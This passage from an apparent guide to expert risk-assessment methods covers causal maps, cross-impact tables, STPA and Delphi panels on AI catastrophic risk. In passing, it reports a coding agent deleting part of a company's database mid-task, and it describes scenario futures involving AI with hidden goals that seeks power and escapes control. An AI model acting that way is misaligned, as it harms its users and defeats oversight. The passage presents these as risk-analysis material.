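| Workshop | Statements | Links | Links per statement |
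|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | 145 | 150 | 1.03 |
| Islanders | 207 | 290 | 1.40 |
| Technical staff | 156 | 197 | 1.26 |

The islanders' workshop produced the most of both, but it also had the most participants, so we can't conclude that a more varied group sees more connections. The first workshop was a pilot, and Ackermann and colleagues say it produced few links because it spent longer sorting risks into themes. Koessler and Schuett describe part of a map from the 2014 article in which missed deadlines, more expensive energy and tenants who do not sign up all contribute to higher costs. Those risks come from different clusters, so listing each cluster separately would have hidden their shared effect.

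Several participants said the workshops had raised risks they had not considered. One contrasted the maps with the usual assessments, in which similar people prepare the document each time and "go where you know". These comments are encouraging, but people can enjoy a workshop that misses the most important risk. The researchers acknowledge that three workshops is a small number and that the regulator and a key supplier did not take part. A map made without the regulator may have too few arrows into and out of regulation, and readers cannot tell from the map whether an arrow is missing because there is no link or because nobody who knew about the link attended.

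People who had not attended found the maps overwhelming and preferred lists, so the researchers reported a mixture of the two. A company's board would probably react the same way, so the invented company's facilitator could show the board one loop at a time, starting with the rush to launch before new rules.

Other groups have since used the approach. *Knowledge Acquisition Using Group Support Systems* (Pyrko, Eden and Howick, 2019) describes three one-day workshops in which experts from seven European cities mapped how the risks to cities affect one another. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Enhancing decision-making through new modelling methods of dependent risks*, planners in Glasgow, Kristiansand, San Sebastián and Rome used a related questionnaire in 2017, and Rome went on to develop early warning systems for extreme weather. The university wrote that account to show the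 value of its research, so it had no reason to include cities where the method didn't help.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses a causal map to look for warning signs in AI development. Experts name milestones on the way to some event, then draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. The group then looks for milestones that make many others possible or form a bottleneck. Progress on one of these would be a sign that a lot more could soon follow.

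They tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as an average adult on the abilities that economically useful work requires. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what was holding machine learning back, and she and Whittlestone turned each limitation into a milestone. Three milestones stood out on their map:

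- **Structured representations:** the system can break what it perceives into separate, abstract parts and recombine them, which might support grammar and mathematical reasoning.
- **Flexible memory:** it can store knowledge and reuse or revise it, which might let it go on learning from new information.
- **Unobservable things:** it can reason about what it cannot see in a scene, such as someone's intentions.

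The 25 experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and call the map "far from definitive". The warning signs come from counting arrows, so they are the opinion of two people, and a few more arrows could change which milestones stand out. Cremer and Whittlestone say the method's accuracy can only be judged by trying it and comparing its forecasts with later research. They also warn that a good map of milestones might speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

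Their advice on what to ask is useful for any mixed panel. A machine-learning researcher can answer from experience when asked about the limitations of the methods she uses every day, but has to speculate when asked for the milestones on the way to human-level AI. The invented company's facilitator could similarly ask the political scientist how governments have responded to past cyberattacks, and let the group connect the answer with the agent.

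A panel can start its map from published pathways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the steps from an initial hazard to harm for six risks: cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A panel could copy the relevant events onto its own map and then look for links between pathways, such as a conflict between states weakening control over an AI system.

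### Putting probabilities on the connections

Cross-impact analysis adds the numbers that most causal maps lack. The organiser lists the events that contribute to an issue along both the top and the side of a table. Experts estimate how likely each event is within a set period, first overall and then assuming, one at a time, that each of the other events occurs. Some versions use a scale from −3 to 3 instead, but Koessler and Schuett recommend asking for probabilities. The organiser then checks the answers for consistency, usually with software, generates scenarios from them, and changes one answer at a time to see which matter most.

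The invented company's panel can try this with three events: a rival releases a similar agent first, the company cuts its release checks short, and a serious incident follows within a year. Different members can supply the numbers.

| Question | Answer | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the rival release first? | 0.5 | The economist, who knows how often firms launch on time, with the product manager, who follows this rival |
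| Will the company cut its checks short? | 0.3 | The product manager, who attends the meetings about the release date |
| And if the rival releases first? | 0.5 | The product manager |
| Will there be a serious incident after short checks? | 0.2 | The machine-learning researcher and the security engineer, who know what the later checks tend to find |
| And after full checks? | 0.05 | The same two, with the systems administrator, who knows how much access clients give the agent |

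The product manager's first three answers imply a fourth, the probability that the company cuts its checks short if the rival does not release first. The probability that the rival releases first and the company cuts its checks short is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The overall probability of short checks is 0.3, which leaves 0.05 for the case where the company cuts its checks short and the rival does not release first. The rival has a 0.5 probability of not releasing first, so the fourth answer is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The facilitator can ask the product manager whether she believes this number. If she thinks it is too low because managers would be tempted to hurry anyway, she needs to change at least one of her other answers.

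Now suppose that the rival affects the chance of an incident only through the checks. The probability of a serious incident is then

- overall: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5%
- if the rival releases first: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%
- if it does not: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5%

The rival's release nearly doubles the risk of an incident with the company's own product. Nobody on the panel could have estimated that alone, because the engineers do not know how managers would react to the rival and the product manager does not know what the skipped checks would have found.

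The assumption about the rival may be wrong. If the two companies' agents would also bid against each other for scarce supplies, the rival's release could cause an incident even after full checks. The panel would then have to estimate the chance of an incident in four cases instead of two, one for each combination of whether the rival releases and whether the checks are done in full.

Changing the answers shows where the company has the most influence. If it guaranteed full checks, the overall risk would fall from 9.5% to 5%. If the rival disappeared, which the company cannot arrange, the risk would fall only to 6.5%.

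The consistency check can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in any single answer. Suppose the product manager says 0.7 instead of 0.5 for short checks after a rival's release, but keeps her overall probability of short checks at 0.3. The probability of a rival's release and short checks together would then be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is impossible because it exceeds the overall probability of short checks. With the other two answers fixed, her answer can be at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

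We can tell from the arithmetic that the answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. The product manager may have exaggerated the pressure from the rival, or she may have given a comfortable overall figure without thinking about the rival. If she stands by 0.7 and accepts 0.1 for the case where the rival doesn't release, her overall figure has to rise to 0.4. The risk of an incident then becomes 11% overall and 15.5% if the rival releases first.

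A full cross-impact table also includes each question in reverse, and the answers are easy to misread. With the original numbers, the chance that the rival released first, given that the company cut its checks short, is 0.25/0.3, or 83%, but this does not mean that short checks cause rivals to release. Koessler and Schuett explain that cross-impact analysis establishes correlations, whereas causal mapping deals with influences. The table leaves out the race between the two companies. To include it, the panel would have to split the events into dated steps, such as the rival's first announcement, the company's response and the rival's next move.

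### Too many questions and too few disasters

For n events, the experts have to give n overall probabilities and n(n − 1) conditional ones, or n² in total. That means nine probabilities for three events, 100 for ten, and 1,444 for the 38 risks on the invented company's list. At one minute each, those 1,444 would take about 24 hours. Koessler and Schuett say that collecting and analysing the opinions can take up to several months.

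A panel can reduce the work by first drawing a causal map, then choosing about six central events and asking only about pairs that an arrow connects. This is why the company's example needed only five answers. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one event has no direct effect on the other, so skipping a pair is justified only if the map is right.

Answers about pairs of events are also not enough to describe every combination. Two events might each be harmless alone but disastrous together, as with the payment limit and the agent's habit of splitting tasks. Fully describing ten events that each either happen or don't would take 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) separate probabilities.

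The simulations have a weakness that matters more for catastrophes. Most cross-impact software uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random outcome for each event, repeats this thousands of times and counts the results. Koessler and Schuett warn that such simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. In the company's example, the three likeliest futures are:

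| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| No early rival, full checks, no incident | 42.75% |
| Early rival, full checks, no incident | 23.75% |
| Early rival, short checks, no incident | 20% |

The likeliest scenarios have a combined probability of 86.5%, and none contains an incident. A manager who read only a summary of them would learn nothing about the outcome that worries the company. If one serious incident in 100 became a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe would be just under one in 1,000, and a simulation with 1,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing none. More runs would help. The panel can also assume the catastrophe has happened and ask which combinations of earlier events could have led to it.

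It is unclear how accurate the technique is. Requiring consistent answers should help, since contradictory answers cannot all be right, but it does not guarantee that any of them are. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the technique's accuracy when they reviewed it in 2023.

### Four futures from 47 conditions

Koessler and Schuett cite one example of cross-impact analysis applied to AI as a whole, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). But Kilian, Ventura and Bailey call their method general morphological analysis, which divides a problem into dimensions and examines combinations of their possible conditions. They used 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, the degree of competition and the strength of international governance. Each dimension had several possible conditions, 47 in all, which made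 more than 15 million combinations.

The researchers sought answers from AI companies, universities, organisations that study existential risk, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums. Participants rated how likely each condition was and how much impact it would have. The researchers received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact. They suggest that people who work in policy and long-range risk analysis are more comfortable with speculative "what if" questions than scientists are. If so, putting such questions only to technical experts would miss many of the answers.

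Participants rated the likelihood of each condition separately, and the researchers averaged these ratings to score each pair. This saved a great deal of effort, since a full cross-impact survey of 47 conditions would have needed about 2,200 answers from each person. But participants never estimated how likely one condition was given another, which is the information that makes cross-impact analysis worthwhile. The scores are best understood as rankings of plausibility, because they don't follow the rules of probability. For example, artificial general intelligence was rated 0.51 and a competitive transition to advanced AI 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53, but the probability of both happening cannot be higher than that of the less likely one. Similarly, the ratings for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 and in over 40 add up to 1.51, when the probabilities of these separate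 outcomes could total at most 1.

After removing inconsistent and duplicate pairs, the researchers had 1,120 left. They used an algorithm to sort these into clusters with similar scores and described a possible future for each of four groups.

| Future | What happens | Main dangers | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward and AI develops slowly in many places | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | After more than 40 years |
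| Accelerating Change | Several powers compete and large technology companies gain power at the expense of states | Institutions cannot keep up | In 20 to 40 years |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited systems spread and interact | Agents pursue the wrong goals and networks become hard to control | In 20 to 40 years |
| Emergence | One centralised project outside the West advances suddenly during an arms race | System failures, hidden goals and AI that seeks power | Within 20 years |

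Participants' scores made Emergence the least likely and most harmful of the four futures. Because the algorithm grouped pairs by their scores, it partly separated mild conditions from severe ones, and the researchers then had to turn each group into a believable story. Kilian and colleagues say they wanted to outline plausible futures rather than predict one. A panel may find the four futures most useful as prompts. For example, a panel that imagined only Emergence might not think of the economist's fear that agents at many firms will place the same orders at once, which belongs in Shadow Intelligent Networks, where no single system is very capable.

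### Managers and regulators as part of the control system

Causal maps and cross-impact tables show how events lead to harm. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the people and machines that have to prevent that harm. Engineers developed it for complex systems, where an accident can happen even when every component works as intended.

STPA divides a system into controllers and the processes they control. A controller gives instructions and uses feedback to decide what to do next. An aircraft's automatic brake and its pilot are both controllers. In a wider analysis, a regulator controls a company through rules and inspections, the company's managers control the release team through deadlines and approvals, and the team controls the agent through its settings. Test results, incident reports and complaints go back up the chain as feedback. This puts political, organisational and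 technical causes in one diagram, and the analyst asks the same questions about every controller, whether it is a minister or a piece of software.

The analysis has five main steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss.
2. They turn each hazard into a constraint. If the hazard is that agents spend money without anyone's knowledge, the constraint is that someone must know about every payment.
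3. They draw the controllers, their instructions and the feedback they receive.
4. They ask how each instruction could be unsafe.
5. They look for causes, such as a broken sensor, a missing report or a controller's false belief about what is happening.

An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, and the invented company's panel can apply them to the order that stops every agent.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
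|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | The engineer on duty waits all weekend for a manager's permission |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | Agents stop at hospitals that have no human buyers left |
| It comes at the wrong time | The fraudulent payments have already gone through |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agents restart before engineers have removed the faulty update |

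The last step would probably have uncovered the engineers' mistaken belief that clients still approve each purchase. That belief could lead them to judge a weakness in the agent harmless when it no longer is. False beliefs are a standard kind of cause in STPA, and the analyst looks for them by asking what each controller believes and where the belief comes from.

Koessler and Schuett advise a company to include in the system only the parts it has some control over, which would leave the regulator out of the company's own analysis. That makes the work more manageable, but the company could still treat a regulator's likely orders as outside events that affect the system, and ask the political scientist what those orders might be.

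Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) notes that the leading companies have published safety frameworks but do not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards. He applied STPA to a scenario from an existing safety case, a structured argument that a company could keep a model under control, and listed unsafe instructions. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes of hazards that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggests using it to check the coverage of existing safeguards, including emergency procedures and tests of models' abilities. An experiment in which two groups analyse the same scenario, one with STPA and one without, could measure how often people miss those causes.

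*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk of people losing control of an AI system. One of its constraints requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. The invented company would find this hard to meet, because its agent became more autonomous when the company turned off the approval step, although the model had not changed. Engineers who repeated only their tests of the model would not have noticed this increase in autonomy. STPA can also deal with harms other than accidents, because analysts choose which losses to include. *E-LENS* (2025) uses it for AI ethics and gives loss of fairness and loss of reputation as examples.

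STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett report that experts still dispute its advantages, and that it may find different causes rather than more of them. STPA also takes a long time to learn and has no standard procedure. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow tie diagram, which puts one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and safeguards in between. A bow tie shows straight chains of cause and effect, so it suits a stolen password better than a race between companies. The invented company could draw one for most of its risks and keep STPA for the order to stop every agent, which nobody there has ever had to give and which involves engineers, managers, clients and possibly a government.

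## Running a Delphi study

In the cross-impact example, each probability came from one, two or three members, and the rest of the panel never questioned it. In a Delphi study, all members answer the same questions anonymously in rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Koessler and Schuett describe the method mainly as a way to collect forecasts, such as the probability that an event will happen within a set period.

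The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in which they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was only about twice the lowest. The trial shows that the method can bring experts' estimates closer together, but nobody ever found out the true number, so it doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

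### From the first question to the last round

1. The facilitator writes the questions and gives each event a threshold and a date.
2. The facilitator decides what will count as consensus and when to stop, and tells the members.
3. Each member answers alone and writes down a reason.
4. The facilitator sends everyone the answers and reasons without names.
5. Members answer again. Anyone who changes an answer explains why, and so does anyone who stays far from the rest.
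6. The facilitator repeats steps 4 and 5 until the stopping rule applies, then reports the final answers and any remaining disagreements.

After an open first round, the facilitator has to merge the answers into a list before anyone can rate them, whereas a closed first round starts from a finished list. The invented company already has 38 risks from its workshop, so it can begin with a closed round on the most central ones. It can include an empty box for panellists to add missing risks, so that whoever wrote the list doesn't decide what the panel can talk about.

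Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, advise facilitators to feed back the mean or median together with everyone's reasons. On a small panel, it also helps to show each answer. If three members say 5% and three say 45%, the median is 25%, which no member believes. The facilitator should also pass on reasons in the members' own words unless this would reveal who wrote them, because a summary tends to keep points that several people made and leave out those that only one member, such as a systems administrator, knew.

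Rowe and Wright suggest panels of 5 to 20 people and say that three rounds are usually enough. Extra rounds take time, and dropouts can make the panel seem to agree more than it does. If five members answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 40%, and the member who answered 40% drops out, the range shrinks from 35 percentage points to 10, though nobody has changed their mind. The facilitator should therefore compare rounds using only the people who answered in both.

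Requiring members to continue until they agree gives tired members a reason to give in. It is better to stop when the answers stop changing, even if they still differ. The invented company could allow at most three rounds, and stop after the second if at most one member's answer has changed by more than five percentage points. It also needs to define consensus before it sees any answers. Otherwise, someone who wants the release to go ahead could choose a definition that supports it.

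Anonymity keeps members from deferring to the boss or to the most confident speaker. It also makes it easier to abandon a view, since the others don't know who held it. Because members respond in writing, they avoid the wait to speak that held back Diehl and Stroebe's groups. The reasons members give let others judge an argument by its content and bring out facts that only one person knows. If the reasons show that two people have understood the question differently, the facilitator can reword it before the next round.

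Delphi studies also have disadvantages. In a meeting, the economist can ask the security engineer what "hijacked" means and get an answer in ten seconds, but in a Delphi study she may have to wait until the next round. The facilitator can reduce this delay by collecting questions and sending out anonymous replies between rounds. Members may also put in less effort if they know that nobody can trace a careless answer to them.

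### How accurate the answers are

Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), compared Delphi groups with two alternatives. Against a plain average of answers that people gave without seeing one another's, Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five, worse in one and tied in two. The evidence that Delphi beats discussion is fairly thin, because if the two were equally good, Delphi would still do better in at least five of the six untied studies about 11% of the time by luck. For the comparison with a plain average, the chance of doing better in at least 12 of 14 by luck is less than 1%.

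Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods. They also warned that laboratory versions differ a lot from the original method. Experimenters often used students and gave them only simple statistics as feedback. A panel of specialists who exchange reasons might do better.

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong (2011) divided 227 people into 11 groups per method and asked them ten factual questions with percentages as answers. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to the correct answer, and the price serves as the group's estimate.) The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. On individual questions, Delphi beat meetings twice and otherwise matched them, while prediction markets never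 beat meetings and did worse on three questions. Delphi was also more accurate than a plain average of the participants' first estimates. Participants nevertheless preferred talking in person.

Graefe and Armstrong chose a task in which participants did not each have different relevant information. Written reasons ought to help most when participants do, as on a mixed panel, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much they would help there.

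Long-range forecasts are harder to check. In *A case study of long-term Delphi accuracy* (2011), Parente and Anderson-Parente went back to a panel's forecasts after 30 years and found that 14 of 18 scenarios had turned out as predicted. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well only about 1.5% of the time. But this is a weak comparison, because someone who expected existing trends to continue might also have got most of them right. One successful panel also cannot show how often such panels succeed. None of this research tests forecasts of catastrophes that have never happened.

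### Information or conformity?

Members' estimates may converge because members have learned something or because they dislike being the odd one out. Suppose the invented company asks its panel how likely it is that, within a year of release, criminals will control agents at 100 or more clients at once. In the first round, the systems administrator writes that her firm tests every software update for a month before installing it. The security engineer writes that the company can block a malicious web page for all agents within minutes.

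| Member | Round 1 | Round 2 | Explanation in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 5% | 20% | A month without a repair gives criminals many more attempts. |
| Security engineer | 10% | 30% | I had assumed that repairs reach every client within a day. |
| Product manager | 10% | 25% | Other trial clients delay updates too. |
| Economist | 15% | 15% | I have nothing to add on updates. |
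| Political scientist | 20% | 15% | Most of the others are lower, and this is not my field. |
| Systems administrator | 40% | 35% | I did not know that the company could block pages. |

The political scientist conformed, and the four members who cited updates or blocked pages responded to information. The numbers alone give a hint of this. If every member had moved the same fraction a of the way towards the first-round median m, an estimate x would have become

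x + a(m − x)

The range would then shrink by the fraction a, but the median would not change. Here the range falls from 35 percentage points to 20, but the median rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, so something other than panellists moving toward the median must have raised it. The political scientist's first answer was closer to the new median than their second, so a third round would be worthwhile.

The same table shows why the company has to define consensus in advance. The second round reaches consensus if two thirds of the members must be within ten percentage points of the median, but not if all of them must be, because the administrator is 12.5 points away.

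A shift in the median shows that participants found something persuasive, but it may still be false. In *The Delphi Technique* (1971), a study of goals for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told participants that a low-rated goal had scored highly, and participants then rated it well above average. Feedback can therefore shape opinions as well as report them, which gives a facilitator considerable power.

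Sharing panellists' reasons offers some protection against agreement on a wrong answer. Rowe and Wright's *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996) reports an experiment in which people who received reasons changed their forecasts less readily than people who received only statistics, but their changes tended to be for the better. A facilitator can run a similar check by adding a few questions whose answers only she knows, such as how many trial clients installed the last update within a week. If the panel's answers to these get closer together without getting closer to the truth, its agreement on the other questions deserves less trust.

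### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used the method on a much larger scale, with 272 experts from 37 countries, to rank the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, let people nominate themselves on a public form, and approached others through professional networks. They invited 826 people through the first two routes, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts, 40% of the panel, came through the public form and professional networks.

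To qualify, experts needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for example at an AI laboratory, policy institute or government AI agency) or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, and most had both. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them.

Between rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's answers and the comments behind them. For at least some questions, an AI-generated summary appeared above the full comments, so participants could check whether the summary was fair. One expert objected to a line in a summary about people who thought that AI systems had no real goals. The expert argued that a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while completing a task is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's, whatever is going on inside it.

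For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including injuries and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
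| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

A fraud costing $200 million and a disaster killing 900,000 people are both "severe" on this scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level might not be equivalent. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it after testing the scale with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They left the level below unchanged to avoid complicating the scale.

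The money threshold changes what the headline figures mean. One expert argued that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that was good for society overall. Neither example comes close to the several million deaths that Koessler and Schuett had in mind when defining catastrophic risk.

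### What the experts concluded

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changed. These are the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
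| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The order within this group means little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. With pragmatic measures, every risk became less severe, but five still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

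Experts may have thought that some risks were easier to reduce, or the highest figures may have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these explanations. But the figure for competitive dynamics fell about as far as the figure for dangerous capabilities despite starting lower, so room to fall cannot be the whole explanation. One expert thought that developers could slow their race quite cheaply, for example by founding a jointly owned insurance company that set minimum safety standards for its members.

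Combining the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent would be a mistake. If each were 10%, the calculation would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe. The researchers never asked about that combined chance, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

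The 21.5% figure is the average of the probabilities the experts gave for a catastrophe, not the share of experts who expected one. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the interactive results, could mislead readers on this point because it describes a chart's bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". The same average could come from a panel in which everyone said 21.5% or from one in which a few people were nearly certain. In this study, the experts differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were.

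The panel also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. It considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, calls this mismatch a responsibility gap. The panel thought the most exposed industries were information, finance and national security.

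For these ratings, consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. It also required more than a set share of experts to choose the median itself. That share is 60% in the paper's methods section but 50% in a supplement. Under the 90% rule, the panel reached consensus on 81% of ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

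The further condition favours extreme ratings. When the median is at the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be there too, whereas a median in the middle can come from answers spread evenly on either side. The stricter 90% rule favours middle ratings, because three possible ratings are within one point of a median in the middle, but only two are within one point of a median at the top. The large difference under this rule therefore suggests that the experts really did agree more about extreme cases.

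### How far the study combined backgrounds

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This meant that the experts rating each risk had some relevant knowledge, but it limited how much people from different fields could question one another. For example, an economist who claimed no expertise in AI systems with conflicting goals would not have rated that risk, and so could not have challenged the estimate.

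The groups overlapped. In total, the experts claimed knowledge of a risk 2,296 times, or about eight risks each, so many of them must have ranged well beyond a single speciality, though they judged their own expertise. The panel lacked people from outside the field of AI risk. The entry rules would have excluded most hospital pharmacists and grid operators, yet the experts rated how vulnerable health care and utilities were. Of the 227 who named their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to governments and frontier AI companies, although less than a tenth of these 227 experts worked for either.

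A specialist from another field might have caught an error in one expert's comment. The expert thought that opaque AI had already killed people, and cited Boeing crashes "due to the AI technology". The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes was a conventional control program that reacted to a faulty sensor. It had not learned its behaviour from data, and people could work out what it had done without new methods of interpretation. An aviation engineer would have known this, but the comment appears uncorrected among the published excerpts.

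Other comments did bring in uncommon knowledge. Almost all the experts rated "accommodation, food and other services" among the least vulnerable sectors. One expert pointed out that it included civil society organisations, and mentioned a 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross that exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The rest of the panel may have read this and thought that hotels and restaurants mattered more to the overall rating. But if the comment came in the last round, nobody had a chance to respond.

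Saeri and colleagues showed every expert all 24 risks and asked them to choose the three that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Choosing at random would have given each risk 12.5%, so concern was fairly widely spread. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by concern.

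The two rankings came from different questions as well as different groups, so the gap between them does not necessarily show that specialists had overlooked dangers that the whole panel could see. Saeri and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People who worry about over-reliance may fear a gradual loss of judgement, which is hard to place on a scale of deaths and dollars, and people may give too much weight to well-known risks outside their own field. Asking everyone to rate the severity of every risk would have separated the effect of the group from that of the question, but it would have made an already long survey much longer.

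A comparison between professions would have been even more useful, but the 14 supplements list the experts' regions, employers and areas of expertise without giving separate results for engineers, economists or lawyers. They also do not show how the ratings changed between rounds, so readers cannot check whether the median moved. The researchers have made their data public, so others may be able to attempt both comparisons.

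The written comments show that at least some experts changed their minds for a reason. One raised the vulnerability of education from "minimally" to "highly" after reading others' comments, citing the AI tools students and teachers now use and schools' uneven computer security. Another kept a dissenting rating for false information, writing "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". A third continued to rate governments as minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud, and compared blaming them to blaming judges for crime. That expert disagreed with the panel about what responsibility means, which more facts about fraud would not have settled.

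The researchers chose these comments partly for clarity, so the selection cannot show how common each reaction was. To save people work, the survey also carried their earlier answers into the next round, so some answers may have stayed the same because keeping them took no effort. The invented company has only six members, so it can ask each of them to enter every number afresh. It can also ask everyone to rate every risk and mark the ones in their own field, then compare the specialists' answers with the rest.

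### Who took part and what they were rating

Saeri and colleagues say that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Limiting experts to their own fields could add to the problem, because people often choose to study what already worries them. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, and its estimate comes from the smallest group in the study. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, though they use a much higher threshold for a catastrophe.

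Of the panel, 68% were men, and 79% of the experts who gave their region lived in Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results. Many panel members are also co-authors of the paper, so their support for its conclusions is not independent.

The researchers kept the description of "pragmatic" measures short because a detailed policy might have made experts argue about the policy. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict international rules. The researchers did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so a company cannot use the ranking alone to decide what to spend money on. The closed list of 24 risks also caused trouble because it included the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, while the scale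 measured only harm to people, institutions and the environment. Experts did not know how to rate that risk, and the researchers left it out of their main charts.

Vasco Grilo raised a different objection in a comment under Slattery's post. He wondered how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all causes, not just AI. If they barely changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might simply associate it with every danger because it is becoming part of everything.

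The two scenarios provide a partial answer. Experts thought that efforts aimed at AI would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, so they must have attributed a good part of that risk to AI. Grilo's suspicion is more plausible for environmental harm, which was not among the risks that fell most and which one expert said had been severe even without AI.

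A facilitator can avoid this ambiguity by asking for two probabilities. The invented company's panel could estimate the chance of a serious shortage of a cancer drug next year if hospitals use the agents, and the chance if they keep their human buyers. The hospital pharmacist, whom the company has still not recruited, would be the best person to answer the second question.

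## Combining experts' probabilities when they disagree

A Delphi study can end with several probabilities for the same event, but whoever decides on a release usually wants one. Suppose the invented company's facilitator asks how likely it is that, within a year of release, split payments cost a single client more than $10 million. The product manager abstains because her bonus depends on the release date. The other five members answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 11.6%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 5.7%. If the company has promised to delay the release for any such risk above 10%, it would have to delay if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other two rules.

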